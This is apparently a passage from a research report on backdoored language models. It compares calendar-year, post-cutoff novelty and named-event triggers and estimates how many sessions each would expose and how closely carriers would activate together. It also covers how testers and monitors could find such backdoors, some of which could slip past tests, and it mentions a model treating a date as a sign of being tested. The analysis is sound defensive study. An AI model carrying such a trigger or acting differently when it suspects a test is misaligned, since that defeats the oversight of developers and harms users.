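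Some events also change routine paperwork. Vietnam's reform removed the district from every postal address and gave most wards new names or boundaries. An address in the new form implies the reform without naming it, and a delivery company's assistant would process such addresses long after the news coverage ended. They would not activate a trigger that needs an explicit reference to the event, but the exposure share of a trigger that responds to the event's consequences could grow.

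### Events written into the system prompt

A developer can put an event into a model's input by mentioning it in the system prompt, and Anthropic's published prompts contain two examples.

The system prompts that Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 included a notice that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 US presidential election and had taken office in January 2025. The prompt for Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, still included it, fifteen months after the vote. According to Willison, Opus 4.6 would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. The prompt for Sonnet 4.6, dated twelve days later, omits the notice, as does the one for Opus 4.7. Willison attributes the removal in Opus 4.7 to its newer cutoff.

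The second example is an event that Claude Opus 5 could not have learned about in training. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Opus 5 came out on 24 July with training data up to May. In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic describes the suspension, explains that Claude knows of it "only from this notice", and instructs the model to confirm the facts if someone asks. A description of the event was therefore in the model's input from launch day, six weeks after the suspension.

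The election notice tells Claude to mention the election only when it is relevant, but the notice's words are in the input whatever the user asks about. If a carrier's backdoor were keyed to an event in such a notice, the exposure share in chats with the notice would be close to 100 percent, and the developer would unknowingly supply the trigger. A notice also stays in place long after public interest in the event has faded.

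It is unclear how many sessions in Claude's apps contain such a notice. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. When he questioned Fable 5.1, it described additional blocks of instructions, which depend on which features are switched on. That is the model's own account, but it is consistent with a rule that he could not find in the published text.

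### How many sessions would mention an event

Without a notice, exposure depends mostly on how often people discuss the event with a chatbot. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10 percent of people use AI chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7 percent in 2025, and that only 1 percent call them their main source of news. The figures come from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

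Use ranges from 5 percent in the oldest age group to 17 percent in the youngest, and from 7 percent among people who get news once a day to 18 percent among the heaviest news consumers. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Two carriers with users in different countries could therefore have quite different exposure to the same event.

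Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 percent ask follow-up questions, 35 percent ask for the latest news and 34 percent ask for summaries. Someone who asks a follow-up question has probably seen the story elsewhere and will probably name it. A request for the latest news doesn't name an event, but the event's name may appear in the search results.

Converting the survey's share of people into the exposure share, which counts sessions, requires assumptions. The Reuters Institute also cites a 2025 finding that 34 percent of people in six markets used a generative AI tool weekly. Dividing the 7 percent who used chatbots for news that year by this figure suggests that about one in five weekly users gets news from them. The ratio is rough because the two samples cover different countries.

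Suppose a general chatbot has 1,000 weekly users, each with twenty sessions a week, and 200 of them use it for news. If each of those 200 has three sessions about news in the week of a major event, and half of these sessions concern that event, 300 of the 20,000 sessions mention it:

$$\frac{200 \times 3 \times 0.5}{1{,}000 \times 20} = 1.5\%$$

With only one news session each, the estimate is 0.5 percent. Only the one-in-five ratio comes from survey data. The number of sessions and the share about one event are guesses, and mentions in work documents would add to the total. Still, the estimate suggests that even a major event might appear in only about one in a hundred sessions with a general chatbot.

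### Vietnam's 2025 reform as a natural experiment

The timing also depends on whether models treat an event as having happened, which can be tested with Vietnam's reform. On one day the country went from 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. Official tables list every change, so each old address has a correct answer. Places the reform did not change serve as a control.

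Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models. In their main test, they asked which province each of 80 wards belonged to, choosing wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name. Each question had three versions: a plain one, one that began with "as of" and a month after the reform, and one that began by naming the reform. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half the wards when the question named the reform. They wrote down this criterion before scoring the final runs, but after a pilot with one model.

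At least 20 models passed. Two more would have, but their runs contained too many empty answers to be valid. Of the 26 models run on local computers, only Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer passed. The others, which had up to 35 billion parameters, gave the new province for at most 5 percent of the wards. Some of them failed because of their age. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has a declared cutoff of August 2024, almost a year before the reform.

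A model's training data can extend past an event without giving the model knowledge of it, perhaps because few of the newest documents mention the event and many older ones contradict it. Phan and Nguyen tested thirteen Claude models. The four oldest (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) showed no knowledge of the reform, and the nine later ones did. Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Haiku 4.5, August 2025 for the two Opus models and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Even Sonnet 4.6's reliable cutoff, early August 2025, is a month after the reform took effect. The first Claude model to show knowledge of it was Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, more than nine months after the event. Phan and Nguyen had stated cutoffs for too few models to check how well a cutoff predicts knowledge of the reform.

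Most of the models that had learned about the reform did not use this knowledge unless something in the question prompted it. On plain questions, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province for at most 11 percent of the wards. These 14 gave only the old province, with no sign that anything had changed, in 14 to 100 percent of their answers. The other six gave only the new province in 24 to 55 percent of cases.

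Adding a date usually changed the answer. Six models gave only the new province for 100 percent of the wards when the question began with a date after the reform, and eight did so when it named the reform. Naming the reform had a larger effect on some models. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province for 20 percent of the wards with a date and 78 percent with the reform's name. Opus 4.8 did so for 14 percent with a date and 60 percent with the name, although with a date alone it often named both provinces, the old one first.

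A model can learn about an event without treating it as current, and this matters for a trigger. If a backdoor depended on the model accepting that the reform had happened, the condition might hold in half of one model's plain sessions and almost none of another's, even though both had learned about the reform. Naming the reform in the input would remove much of that difference between the models.

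The wording of a question also affected which provincial map some models seemed to treat as current. When Phan and Nguyen asked about a ward by its new name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of answers. When the question used an old ward and district without naming the province, the same models gave only the old province in 85 to 96 percent of answers. They may reasonably have taken the old address as a question about the old map. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the new names, and Haiku 5.5 for 49 percent, so their default to the old province seems to depend less on the wording.

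Four models, including Haiku 5.5 and Muse Glimmer, also had only partial knowledge of the event. They could name the new province for 68 to 84 percent of the merged wards, but could name the new ward for at most 4 percent of those whose names had changed.

### Events that a model never learned about

Models in service on the day of an event have not learned about it in training, just as some of the tested models had not learned about the reform. Most of those models gave no better answers when the question named the reform, but three did, and one of them, MiniMax-M3, went from 0 to 43 percent correct. Phan and Nguyen suspect that it guessed a likely neighbouring province once it learned that provinces had merged. A model can therefore act on an event named in the input without having learned about it in training, though few did so from the name alone.

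Documents had a much larger effect. Seven small models that lacked knowledge of the reform answered 71 to 98 percent of questions correctly when given a passage written after it. When given one passage from before the reform and one from after, they gave outdated answers to 14 to 30 percent of questions. Five models with knowledge of the reform did so for 0 to 5 percent, although they also differed in size or developer. If models handle other events in the same way, a news article in the input could make even a small backdoored model treat an event as real, but an older document beside it could partly undo the effect.

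### Where the date is placed

Phan and Nguyen also compared putting the date in the system prompt with putting it in the question, using wards whose question did not name the old province. In some runs the models generated intermediate reasoning text before answering. The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province. The groups of models overlap but are not identical.

| Position of a date after the reform | Reasoning | Answers with only the old province |
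|---|---|---|
| System prompt, "today is" | Off | 68 to 100% for 10 of 12 models |
| Earlier turn, or result from a date tool | Off | 69 to 99% |
| Question, "as of" | Off | 10 to 86% for 7 of 8 models, 1% for Sonnet 5.5 |
| Question, "as of" | On | None for 7 of 8 models |

Putting the date in the system prompt, as most services do, was therefore a weak way to make answers reflect an event's consequences. Reasoning helped some models more than others. With the date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi K3 still gave only the old province 70 to 78 percent of the time when they reasoned, while Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 90 percent of its answers. Phan and Nguyen tentatively suggest that models take a date in the system prompt as the present date and a date in the question as part of what the user is asking about.

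A tool for looking up the date made little difference. Without instructions to use it, five of six models never called it, and the sixth, GPT-6 Luna, called it for 29 percent of the questions but still answered with the old province every time.

The software around a model can greatly change its answers even when the weights stay the same, as three tests of Muse Glimmer show. Its chat template includes the current date and a cutoff. With that block, the model gave only the new province for 55 percent of the wards. Without it, the figure fell to 9 percent. When the block contained a date before the reform, 99 percent of the model's answers gave only the old province.

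Phan and Nguyen planned the analysis of dates after seeing their first results, so it is more likely to include chance findings than the tests they specified in advance. Most conditions ran only once. When they repeated one set of 80 questions three times for four models, overall rates moved by up to 10 points, and in two conditions fewer than 60 percent of the questions received the same label every time. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, so the test can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Hosted services may also have added a date that the researchers couldn't see, as one did for GPT-5.5.

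The experiment used templated questions about one reform in one language, and nobody planted a backdoor in any of the models. It measured which province a model names, and that answer may not match the internal state a backdoor would depend on.

### Onset within days, then decay

For a carrier in service on the day of the event, $t_E$, let $m_i^*$ be the peak share of sessions that refer to the event. Suppose that this share rises steadily to its peak over a period $R$, and that the carrier responds to every reference. If the peak is at least as high as the threshold, the onset is

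$$T_i = t_E + \frac{\theta}{m_i^*}\,R$$

After the peak, suppose that the share halves every $H$ days. It then stays above the threshold for another

$$D_i = H \log_2\frac{m_i^*}{\theta}$$

Neither formula includes the cutoff $c_i$. The table uses a threshold of 1 percent, a rise of two days and a half-life of one week. The rise time, half-life and peaks are assumptions about how public attention behaves, although the peak for the general chatbot comes from the estimate above.

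| Carrier | Peak share of sessions | Onset after the event | Time above 1% after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| News assistant with search | 60% | 48 minutes | 41 days |
| General chatbot | 1.5% | 32 hours | 4 days |
| Coding assistant | 0.1% | None | None |

On these assumptions, the two carriers with an onset start within 32 hours after the event, and so within 32 hours of each other, even if their cutoffs differ by years. If attention rose more slowly, the gap between them would grow in proportion. If attention took a week to peak, the news assistant would start less than three hours after the event and the general chatbot almost five days after it.

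If the general chatbot peaked at 0.5 percent, the lower estimate, it would never reach a 1 percent threshold and so would have no onset. Many ordinary assistants might be left out of the spread for the same reason, which makes it easy to overstate synchrony.

The total exposure would also be small for most carriers. Over the whole rise and decay, the general chatbot's sessions about the event add up to about four hours of its normal traffic. A notice in the system prompt would expose as many sessions in its first four hours. If one developer added the notice to several carriers' prompts in a single update, those carriers would all start within minutes, as they would with a new calendar year. Developers need not add the notice on the day of the event, so it could activate carriers from different developers weeks apart.

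A backdoored model released after the event reaches onset late or not at all. If the news assistant and the general chatbot were released four weeks after the event, 4.6 percent of the news assistant's sessions would still mention it, so its onset would be its release day. Only about 0.1 percent of the general chatbot's sessions would mention it, which is below the 1 percent threshold for onset. Synchronous activation is therefore possible mainly among models already in service when the event happens.

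### Why a past event scatters activation

If a model carrying the backdoor is released long after the event, its training data may include the event. This does not activate a trigger that depends on the input, but users still mention old events at a low, fairly constant rate. If that rate is above the threshold, activation begins at release; otherwise, it does not begin until something revives interest in the event. Either way, the date of the event no longer affects the timing.

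Anthropic included a notice about the 2024 election in the prompts of several Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released on 29 September 2025, 15 October 2025 and 5 February 2026 respectively. If three hypothetical models with these release dates and this notice had a backdoor keyed to the election, it would have activated in each model's app at about launch. The activations would have been spread over more than four months, starting almost eleven months after the vote. In a fourth model with the dates and prompt of Sonnet 4.6, which had no notice, activation would have depended on what users mentioned.

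A backdoor could also depend on whether the model believes the event has happened. The condition would then hold in some undated sessions from launch, at a rate that varies by model. In Phan and Nguyen's test, Sonnet 5.5 named only the new province in about half of its plain answers with reasoning off, but in 9 percent with reasoning on. Two operators using the same weights with different reasoning settings could therefore have different exposure shares, and one might pass a threshold that the other doesn't.

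An anniversary, a trial or a film can bring an old event back into conversation for a few days. Backdoored models that usually see slightly too few mentions of the event to activate would then activate together, while those that already saw enough would have activated on their own release dates. This could produce a small cluster of activations long after the event, and investigators might trace the cluster to the revival and miss the earlier activations.

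## The three triggers compared on one population of models

Nobody has identified a real population of models carrying such a backdoor, so this section compares the three triggers on one invented population. Five models, A to E, contain the same backdoor, and each handles a fifth of the population's sessions.

| Model | Training data end | Release |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
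| B | July 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| C | November 2025 | 1 April 2026 |
| D | March 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| E | September 2026 | 1 February 2027 |

Each model comes out four or five months after its training data end, which is within the range for Anthropic's recent models. The cutoffs span twenty months, a plausible range for a mix of developers. All five models stay in service until at least the end of March 2027, so model A serves for 21 months, which is long by current standards, though Claude Haiku 3 served for longer. The onset threshold is 1 percent of sessions, and concentration is measured over a 30-day window.

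### Onsets under each trigger

For the calendar-year trigger, suppose the condition is the year 2027, every session states the correct date, and every model adopts it. Models A to D are in service on 1 January 2027, so their exposure shares go from zero to 100 percent that day. E does not exist yet and meets the condition in its first session, on 1 February. The spread is 31 days. Four of the five models start inside one 30-day window, so the concentration is 80 percent. A 31-day window would include E and raise the concentration to 100 percent.

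For the novelty trigger, each onset depends on how much recent material a model handles at release. In the earlier illustration, 40 percent of sessions contained a datable fact, and the newest such fact was on average six months old. A model whose knowledge is four to five months old at release would then meet something newer than its training data in 19 to 23 percent of its sessions. Even if it registered only a tenth of that material as new, it would pass the 1 percent threshold on its first day. The five onsets therefore fall on the five release dates, from 1 July 2025 to 1 February 2027, a spread of 580 days, or 19 months.

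The shortest gap between two releases is the 90 days between B and C, so no 30-day window contains more than one onset. The concentration is therefore 20 percent, the lowest possible for five equally used models. If the five onsets fell at random over the same 580 days instead of following the regular release schedule, at least two would land within 30 days of each other about 69 percent of the time.

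For the named-event trigger, the event happens on 15 March 2027 and comes up in conversations with every model within a week. All five models are in service at that time, so the spread is at most seven days and the concentration is 100 percent.

| Trigger | Onsets | Spread | 30-day concentration | Sessions exposed in mid-March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2027, stated in every session | A to D on 1 January 2027, E on 1 February | 31 days | 80% | 100% |
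| Anything newer than the training data | The five release dates | 580 days | 20% | About 35% |
| Event on 15 March 2027 | 15 to 22 March 2027 | Up to 7 days | 100% | About 1.5% |

The last column ranks the triggers in a different order, based on the earlier estimates and the assumption that the models register all new material. The named event has the highest concentration, but on the estimate for a general chatbot, only about 15 sessions in a thousand would mention it. The calendar year comes second on concentration but exposes every session once E is in service. A planter who wanted many models to start together would rank the triggers by concentration, while an operator estimating the damage in a given week would care more about the last column.

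Concentration also depends on the window. If the event reaches the five models 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 days after it happens, the named-event trigger's concentration in a two-day window is 60 percent. The calendar-year trigger's is still 80 percent, because the new year reaches every time zone within 26 hours.

The event and the calendar year differ by 20 points in this example only because E comes out after 1 January and before 15 March. If the event happened on 15 March 2026 instead, only A and B would be in service. C would follow 17 days later, when mentions would have fallen to about 0.3 percent of sessions, assuming that they halve every week, so the event's concentration would be 40 percent. A trigger for the year 2026 would also score 40 percent, because A would already be in service and B would come out on New Year's Day. For both triggers, concentration mostly reflects how much of the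 population is in service on the day and how much of it receives evidence of the change.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Calendar year | Novelty | Named event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| No session states a date | No onset | 20% | 100% |
| Date in 5, 20, 50 and 95% of sessions for A to D | 80% | 20% | 100% |
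| Event reaches only three models, which have search | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Onset threshold of 10% | 80% | 20% | No onset |
| Each model serves 13 months | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Each model serves 6 months | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A sixth, older open-weight model with a frozen date | 67% | 17% | 100% |

If models are given no date and assume the year in which their training data end, A, B and C assume 2025, and D and E assume 2026. No model assumes 2027, so none activates, and the calendar-year trigger drops from second place to last. The first model to activate would be a successor trained on data from 2027, which at the same lag would appear in about June 2027.

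The assumed year can be wrong. If it ran a year ahead for both D and E, they would meet the 2027 condition from launch, D on 1 September 2026 and E on 1 February 2027. The concentration would be 20 percent, the same as for novelty. Assuming too early a year seems more common. Among the 13 base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the year implied by verb tense matched the cutoff year in four, was earlier in eight and was later in one. The pattern may not hold for chat assistants, which have had further training.

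By contrast, all five models would meet a "2025 or later" trigger from launch without needing a date, and would start activating at exactly the same times as with the novelty trigger.

Most open-weight models probably see a date in only some sessions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the chat templates of six open models from five developers. All six templates write a date into the prompt by default. Five take it from the computer's clock, while Llama 3.1's falls back on a fixed date in July 2024.

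Two of the other templates, for IBM's Granite 3.3 and Mistral Small, put the date in a default system message. An operator who writes a system message replaces the default and the date with it. The same model can therefore receive the date when a hobbyist runs it without a system message but not when a company deploys it with one.

In the example, suppose that A states the date in 5 percent of its sessions, B in 20 percent, C in 50 percent and D in 95 percent. All four still pass the 1 percent threshold on 1 January, so the concentration stays at 80 percent. The damage would be much smaller, because only 34 percent of the population's sessions meet the condition that day:

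$$0.2 \times (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.95) = 0.34$$

With a 10 percent threshold, A would have no onset and the concentration would be 60 percent. The calendar year would lose its lead over novelty only if at most one of the four models stated the date often enough to pass the threshold. That could happen if one provider added the date centrally and the other models ran with operators' own instructions.

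The baseline assumes that users mention the event in 1.5 percent of sessions. At the lower estimate of 0.5 percent, mentions alone would not pass the threshold, so the event would activate only models that retrieve news. If only C, D and E search the web, the event's concentration is 60 percent, and the calendar-year trigger ranks first. If four models search, those two triggers tie, and if only one does, the event does no better than the post-cutoff trigger.

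Raising the threshold has an even larger effect. With a 10 percent threshold, no model reaches onset at a mention rate of 1.5 percent, while the other two triggers keep their scores. The named-event trigger therefore ranks first only if a model counts as activated when the trigger fires in very few of its sessions.

**Faster replacement.** In the baseline, A is still running 20 months after its release. If every model served for 13 months, as is typical of Anthropic's recent models, A would leave service on 1 August 2026 and B on 1 February 2027. The condition would hold for B, C and D on 1 January and for C, D and E on 15 March, so both triggers would score 60 percent. If every model served for exactly 12 months, B would retire on 1 January, and the calendar-year trigger would fall to 40 percent while the event trigger stayed at 60. With six months of service, only D would be running on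 1 January and only E on 15 March, so all three triggers would score 20 percent.

The post-cutoff trigger's concentration is the same in all of these cases, because each model activates on its release date, before anyone can retire it. The concentration would rise only if developers released their models closer together. Matching the calendar-year trigger's 80 percent would take four releases within 30 days.

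The lower scores can make the population look safer than it is. A retired carrier's use stays in the total, so the concentration falls even if its users have moved to another carrier. With 13 months of service, B, C and D would be the only carriers running on 1 January 2027, and every session the population handled that day would be exposed.

**Old open-weight models.** Suppose a sixth model, F, has training data up to December 2023, came out on 1 August 2024 and handles as much use as each of the others. Its template always gives a date in July 2024, so F never meets the 2027 condition, and the calendar-year trigger's concentration drops to four models in six, or 67 percent. It would be 83 percent if F's operators supplied the correct date. The named-event trigger stays at 100 percent because users can still tell F about the event. The novelty trigger's spread grows from 19 months to 30,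 and its concentration falls to 17 percent.

The order changes only if F is very popular. If F accounts for a share $w$ of all use and the other five split the rest equally, the calendar year scores $0.8(1-w)$, while novelty scores at least $w$ from F's onset alone. Novelty overtakes the calendar year once F accounts for more than 44 percent of use. This result depends on treating every copy of F as one carrier with one start date. Operators install open weights at different times, so counting each installation separately would scatter the onsets again.

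### A joint peak from a common surprise

Exposure to a post-cutoff trigger can peak in many models at the same time, even if it began at different times in each. An unforeseen event is newer than the training data of every model in service when it happens. If many people bring it up, exposure rises in all of those models at once.

Let $p_i$ be the exposure share of model $i$ just before the surprise, and let $q$ be the share of sessions that mention it. If the mentions fall evenly across sessions and the model registers every one as new, the exposure share becomes

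$$p_i' = 1 - (1 - p_i)(1 - q)$$

On 15 March 2027, the five models' knowledge is between 5.5 and 25.5 months old. If they register all new material, their exposure shares range from 24 to 39 percent and average 35 percent. A surprise that appears in 1.5 percent of sessions raises the average by one percentage point, which an operator would hardly notice. One that appears in 20 percent of sessions raises it to 48 percent.

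The peak stands out more when models fail to register most new material. Suppose they register only 20 percent of it in ordinary times but every mention of the surprise event. That 20 percent is about the rate at which one model in Zhang and Stadie's test misclassified real news as fabricated. The table gives the exposure shares before the event and at its peak.

| Model | Age of knowledge on 15 March 2027 | Before the surprise | Surprise in 3% of sessions | Surprise in 20% of sessions |
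|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.5 months | 7.9% | 10.6% | 26.3% |
| B | 19.5 months | 7.7% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| C | 15.5 months | 7.4% | 10.2% | 25.9% |
| D | 11.5 months | 6.8% | 9.6% | 25.5% |
| E | 5.5 months | 4.8% | 7.7% | 23.8% |

With a threshold of 10 percent, none of the models would have an onset in ordinary times, because exposure at this rate can never exceed 8 percent. A surprise in 3 percent of sessions would push A, B and C over the threshold in the same week. A surprise in 6 percent of sessions would do the same for all five, raising the novelty trigger's concentration from zero to 100 percent. The novelty trigger would then activate the models together, as a named-event trigger would, although nobody could have named the event in advance.

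With a 1 percent threshold, no surprise would change the measured synchrony, because every model passed the threshold on its release date. The spread would stay at 580 days and the concentration at 20 percent, even if a surprise that appeared in 20 percent of sessions nearly quadrupled average exposure. Operators would have to track total exposure $E(t)$ over time to see the joint peak.

How large $q$ could become is uncertain. Twenty percent is more than ten times the estimate for a major news event in a general chatbot. A surprise on the scale of the 2020 pandemic might bring $q$ close to that, because it would affect travel plans, staff rotas, school letters and other documents that people give to assistants without meaning to discuss the news. Developers could also cause a peak if several of them added a notice about the event to their system prompts at about the same time.

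The peak would be temporary. If mentions halved every week, surprise would fall from 20 percent of sessions at its peak to about 1.3 percent four weeks later, and all five models would be below the 10 percent threshold again.

### Whether carriers would behave alike

So far, every model has acted on the trigger whenever its condition held. Suppose instead that A acts in 90 percent of such sessions, B in 70, C in 50, D in 20 and E in 5, and count an onset when the backdoor acts in 1 percent of all sessions. The calendar year's concentration stays at 80 percent, since even D acts in a fifth of its sessions from 1 January. With the novelty trigger, E starts about five days later and the other onsets don't change. The named event is affected most. At its peak it appears in 1.5 percent of sessions, so A acts in 1.35 percent of all sessions and B in 1.05 percent, while the other three stay below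 the threshold. The event's concentration therefore falls from 100 to 40 percent.

A model may also have lost the backdoor during later training. Suppose that each of the four models in service on 1 January has an even chance of having kept it. On average, two of the four activate. If the losses are independent, all four activate only about 6 percent of the time:

$$0.5^4 \approx 0.06$$

If similar training makes the models keep or lose the backdoor together, all four activate half the time. The average number of models that activate is the same as if they were independent, but all four activating is eight times as likely. The similarity of the models therefore matters a great deal to anyone relying on one as a backup for another.

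No study has measured how closely backdoor triggers would synchronize activation across models. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* analysed the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give about 13 percent. On the second, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

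The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to its own ranking. With 20 firms and random rankings, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get the worst outcome, no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 percent. Some of these rejections are not errors, because the firms advertised the same job and a poorly suited applicant should rank low everywhere.

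Buying models from several companies doesn't remove the overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared 38 models and found that, after correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs shared wrong answers about half as often as the most similar pairs, though still more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a similar result for software. Five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 programs to one specification, and the programs had substantial failures in common.

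Forecasting gives a higher figure, but it needs more caution. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge. The models tested are also older ones.

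Even copies of one model don't make identical mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral one. For $N$ forecasters with correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

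so ten copies are worth about 1.4. For a backdoor, this suggests that two deployments of the same weights would activate at similar rates, while their responses in any one session could still differ.

Part of the measured overlap may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* reanalysed two leaderboards, adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. Among OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, because questions that all of them got wrong counted as hard. Adding models from other companies brought it back. The paper could not determine whether the models were independent or so similar that the method had no contrast to work with.

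Models with a calendar-year backdoor could fail together on 1 January, even if they have nothing else in common, because they would all receive the same input. Similarity between the models would affect how many of them respond on that date.

Studies of shared vulnerabilities are closer to backdoors, because they look for inputs that make models misbehave. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different attacks were needed to get harmful answers from every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on outputs from the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of six models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and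 then to 1.7. In a group of ten small models, this shared weakness grew faster than the weakness of each model on its own, so a developer testing one model at a time could miss most of the change.

Shared training can thus give different models the same weak points. But those weak points were accidental, and the researchers had to search for inputs that exploited them. They did not test whether a planted trigger would also transfer from one model to another.

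There is also evidence that models react differently to the same date. Zahran and colleagues measured how much each date from 2024 to 2026 changed the output of six models. The month mattered most for the two Llama models, and January dates changed the smaller Llama model's output five times as much as a typical date did. The year mattered most for Mistral Small and gpt-oss-20b. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong when the date changed ranged from 2.7 percent for Mistral Small to 15.9 percent for SmolLM3, a small model.

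Even within a single model, a weakness can depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a Llama model when its system prompt gave one particular date. Under eight other dates, between 68 and 85 percent of the prompts still worked. Because each prompt had been selected for succeeding once, some would probably have failed after any small change. Nobody had planted a backdoor in these models, and a model trained to respond to a particular year might do so far more consistently than one that is accidentally sensitive to it.

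Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence of shared triggers. Two models can make the same errors because they learned from similar text or because the questions were hard, without either having a backdoor. Models that rarely make the same errors could also share a backdoor if one poisoned source reached both. The error studies test every model on a fixed set of questions, with no passage of time, so they provide no activation times to compare. They do support the view that shared data and shared teacher models leave similar traces, which makes it more plausible that many models could carry the same backdoor. Measuring synchrony would require planting the same trigger in laboratory models with different training cutoffs, then running them through the same sequence of simulated dates and news.

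## What each trigger would show to testers and monitors

Testers can look for a backdoor before it activates by recreating its trigger condition, while monitors can notice a change in behaviour afterward. Ordinary performance tests would probably show nothing. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compared models backdoored during pretraining with clean models. Their average benchmark scores were within one point of each other at every size (58.5 against 58.3 percent at 4 billion parameters, for example), and the poisoned models rarely if ever misbehaved on harmless prompts. Testers therefore have to produce the trigger condition, or something close to it, which is much easier for some triggers than for others.

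### Testing future years

To test for a calendar-year trigger, a tester can write a future date into the system prompt and repeat the usual tests. A single round of tests dated 2050 would cover every open-ended condition that starts by then, such as "2027 or later" or "2040 or later". If the model misbehaves, five more rounds, each halving the range, would find the starting year among the 24 from 2027 to 2050. An exact-year condition needs a separate round for each year, so the same range would take 24 rounds, which most developers could manage.

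Each round has to be long enough to catch a backdoor that acts only some of the time. If it acts in a share $a$ of the test conversations, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-a)}$$

This gives 9 conversations if the backdoor acts in 30 percent of them, and 299 if it acts in 1 percent. The tests must also include tasks where the hidden behaviour can occur. A backdoor that adds security holes to code won't show up in a test of history questions, and even in a coding test someone has to find the holes.

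Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year often changes the year a model gives when asked, but rarely the year implied by its verb tenses. A test that states a year may therefore miss a backdoor that depends on the implied year. Such a backdoor would also not respond to the date that operators supply on 1 January, so it would not activate in step with the calendar. Tests with stated years best cover the calendar-year backdoors that could activate in many models at once.

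A future date may also look false to the model. Gemini 3 sometimes treated the correct date as a sign that it was being tested, and a date of 2031 alongside search results from 2026 would be even less convincing. A careful tester would change the dates in emails, log files and documents to match, but could not supply real news from 2031.

Testers might expose a backdoor set for 2028 with a test dated 2030. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Dates might work the same way. But Matsuoka notes that in some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made near misses less likely to produce the hidden behaviour, so testing every year is safer than relying on neighbouring ones.

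### Testing with new material and with events

A novelty trigger is likely to activate in any trial that uses current text. In the earlier illustration, 16 percent of sessions on release day contained a fact newer than the model's training data. If the model detected a fifth of those facts as new, about 3 percent of sessions would meet the trigger condition, and a trial of 100 release-day sessions would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that did. A company that tried the model on its staff's daily work for a week would meet the condition many times.

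A fixed set of older texts never sets off a post-cutoff trigger, so testers need to keep adding recent material and compare the model's work on it with its work on similar tasks from before the cutoff. Even then, they may not recognise the backdoor, because a model that falsifies its summary of a new court ruling looks much like one that has misunderstood a ruling it never learned about. Testers would have to check the summary against the ruling and ask whether the errors are worse, or more consistent, than ignorance would explain.

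Testers can cover past events with a list, and scheduled events with an invented report, such as one on the opening of the 2028 Olympics. For unforeseen events, they can only guess at categories, such as bank failures, assassinations and epidemics, and write a few reports for each. Forty categories with five reports each would need only 200 tests, but would miss any kind of event that nobody thought of.

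A model may also dismiss invented reports, as the models in Zhang and Stadie's test nearly always did. A backdoor that requires the model to accept that an event has happened might then stay dormant in the test and activate when the real report arrives. Putting the event in a document may work better than asserting it in a question, as it did in Phan and Nguyen's study.

### Synchrony and exposure

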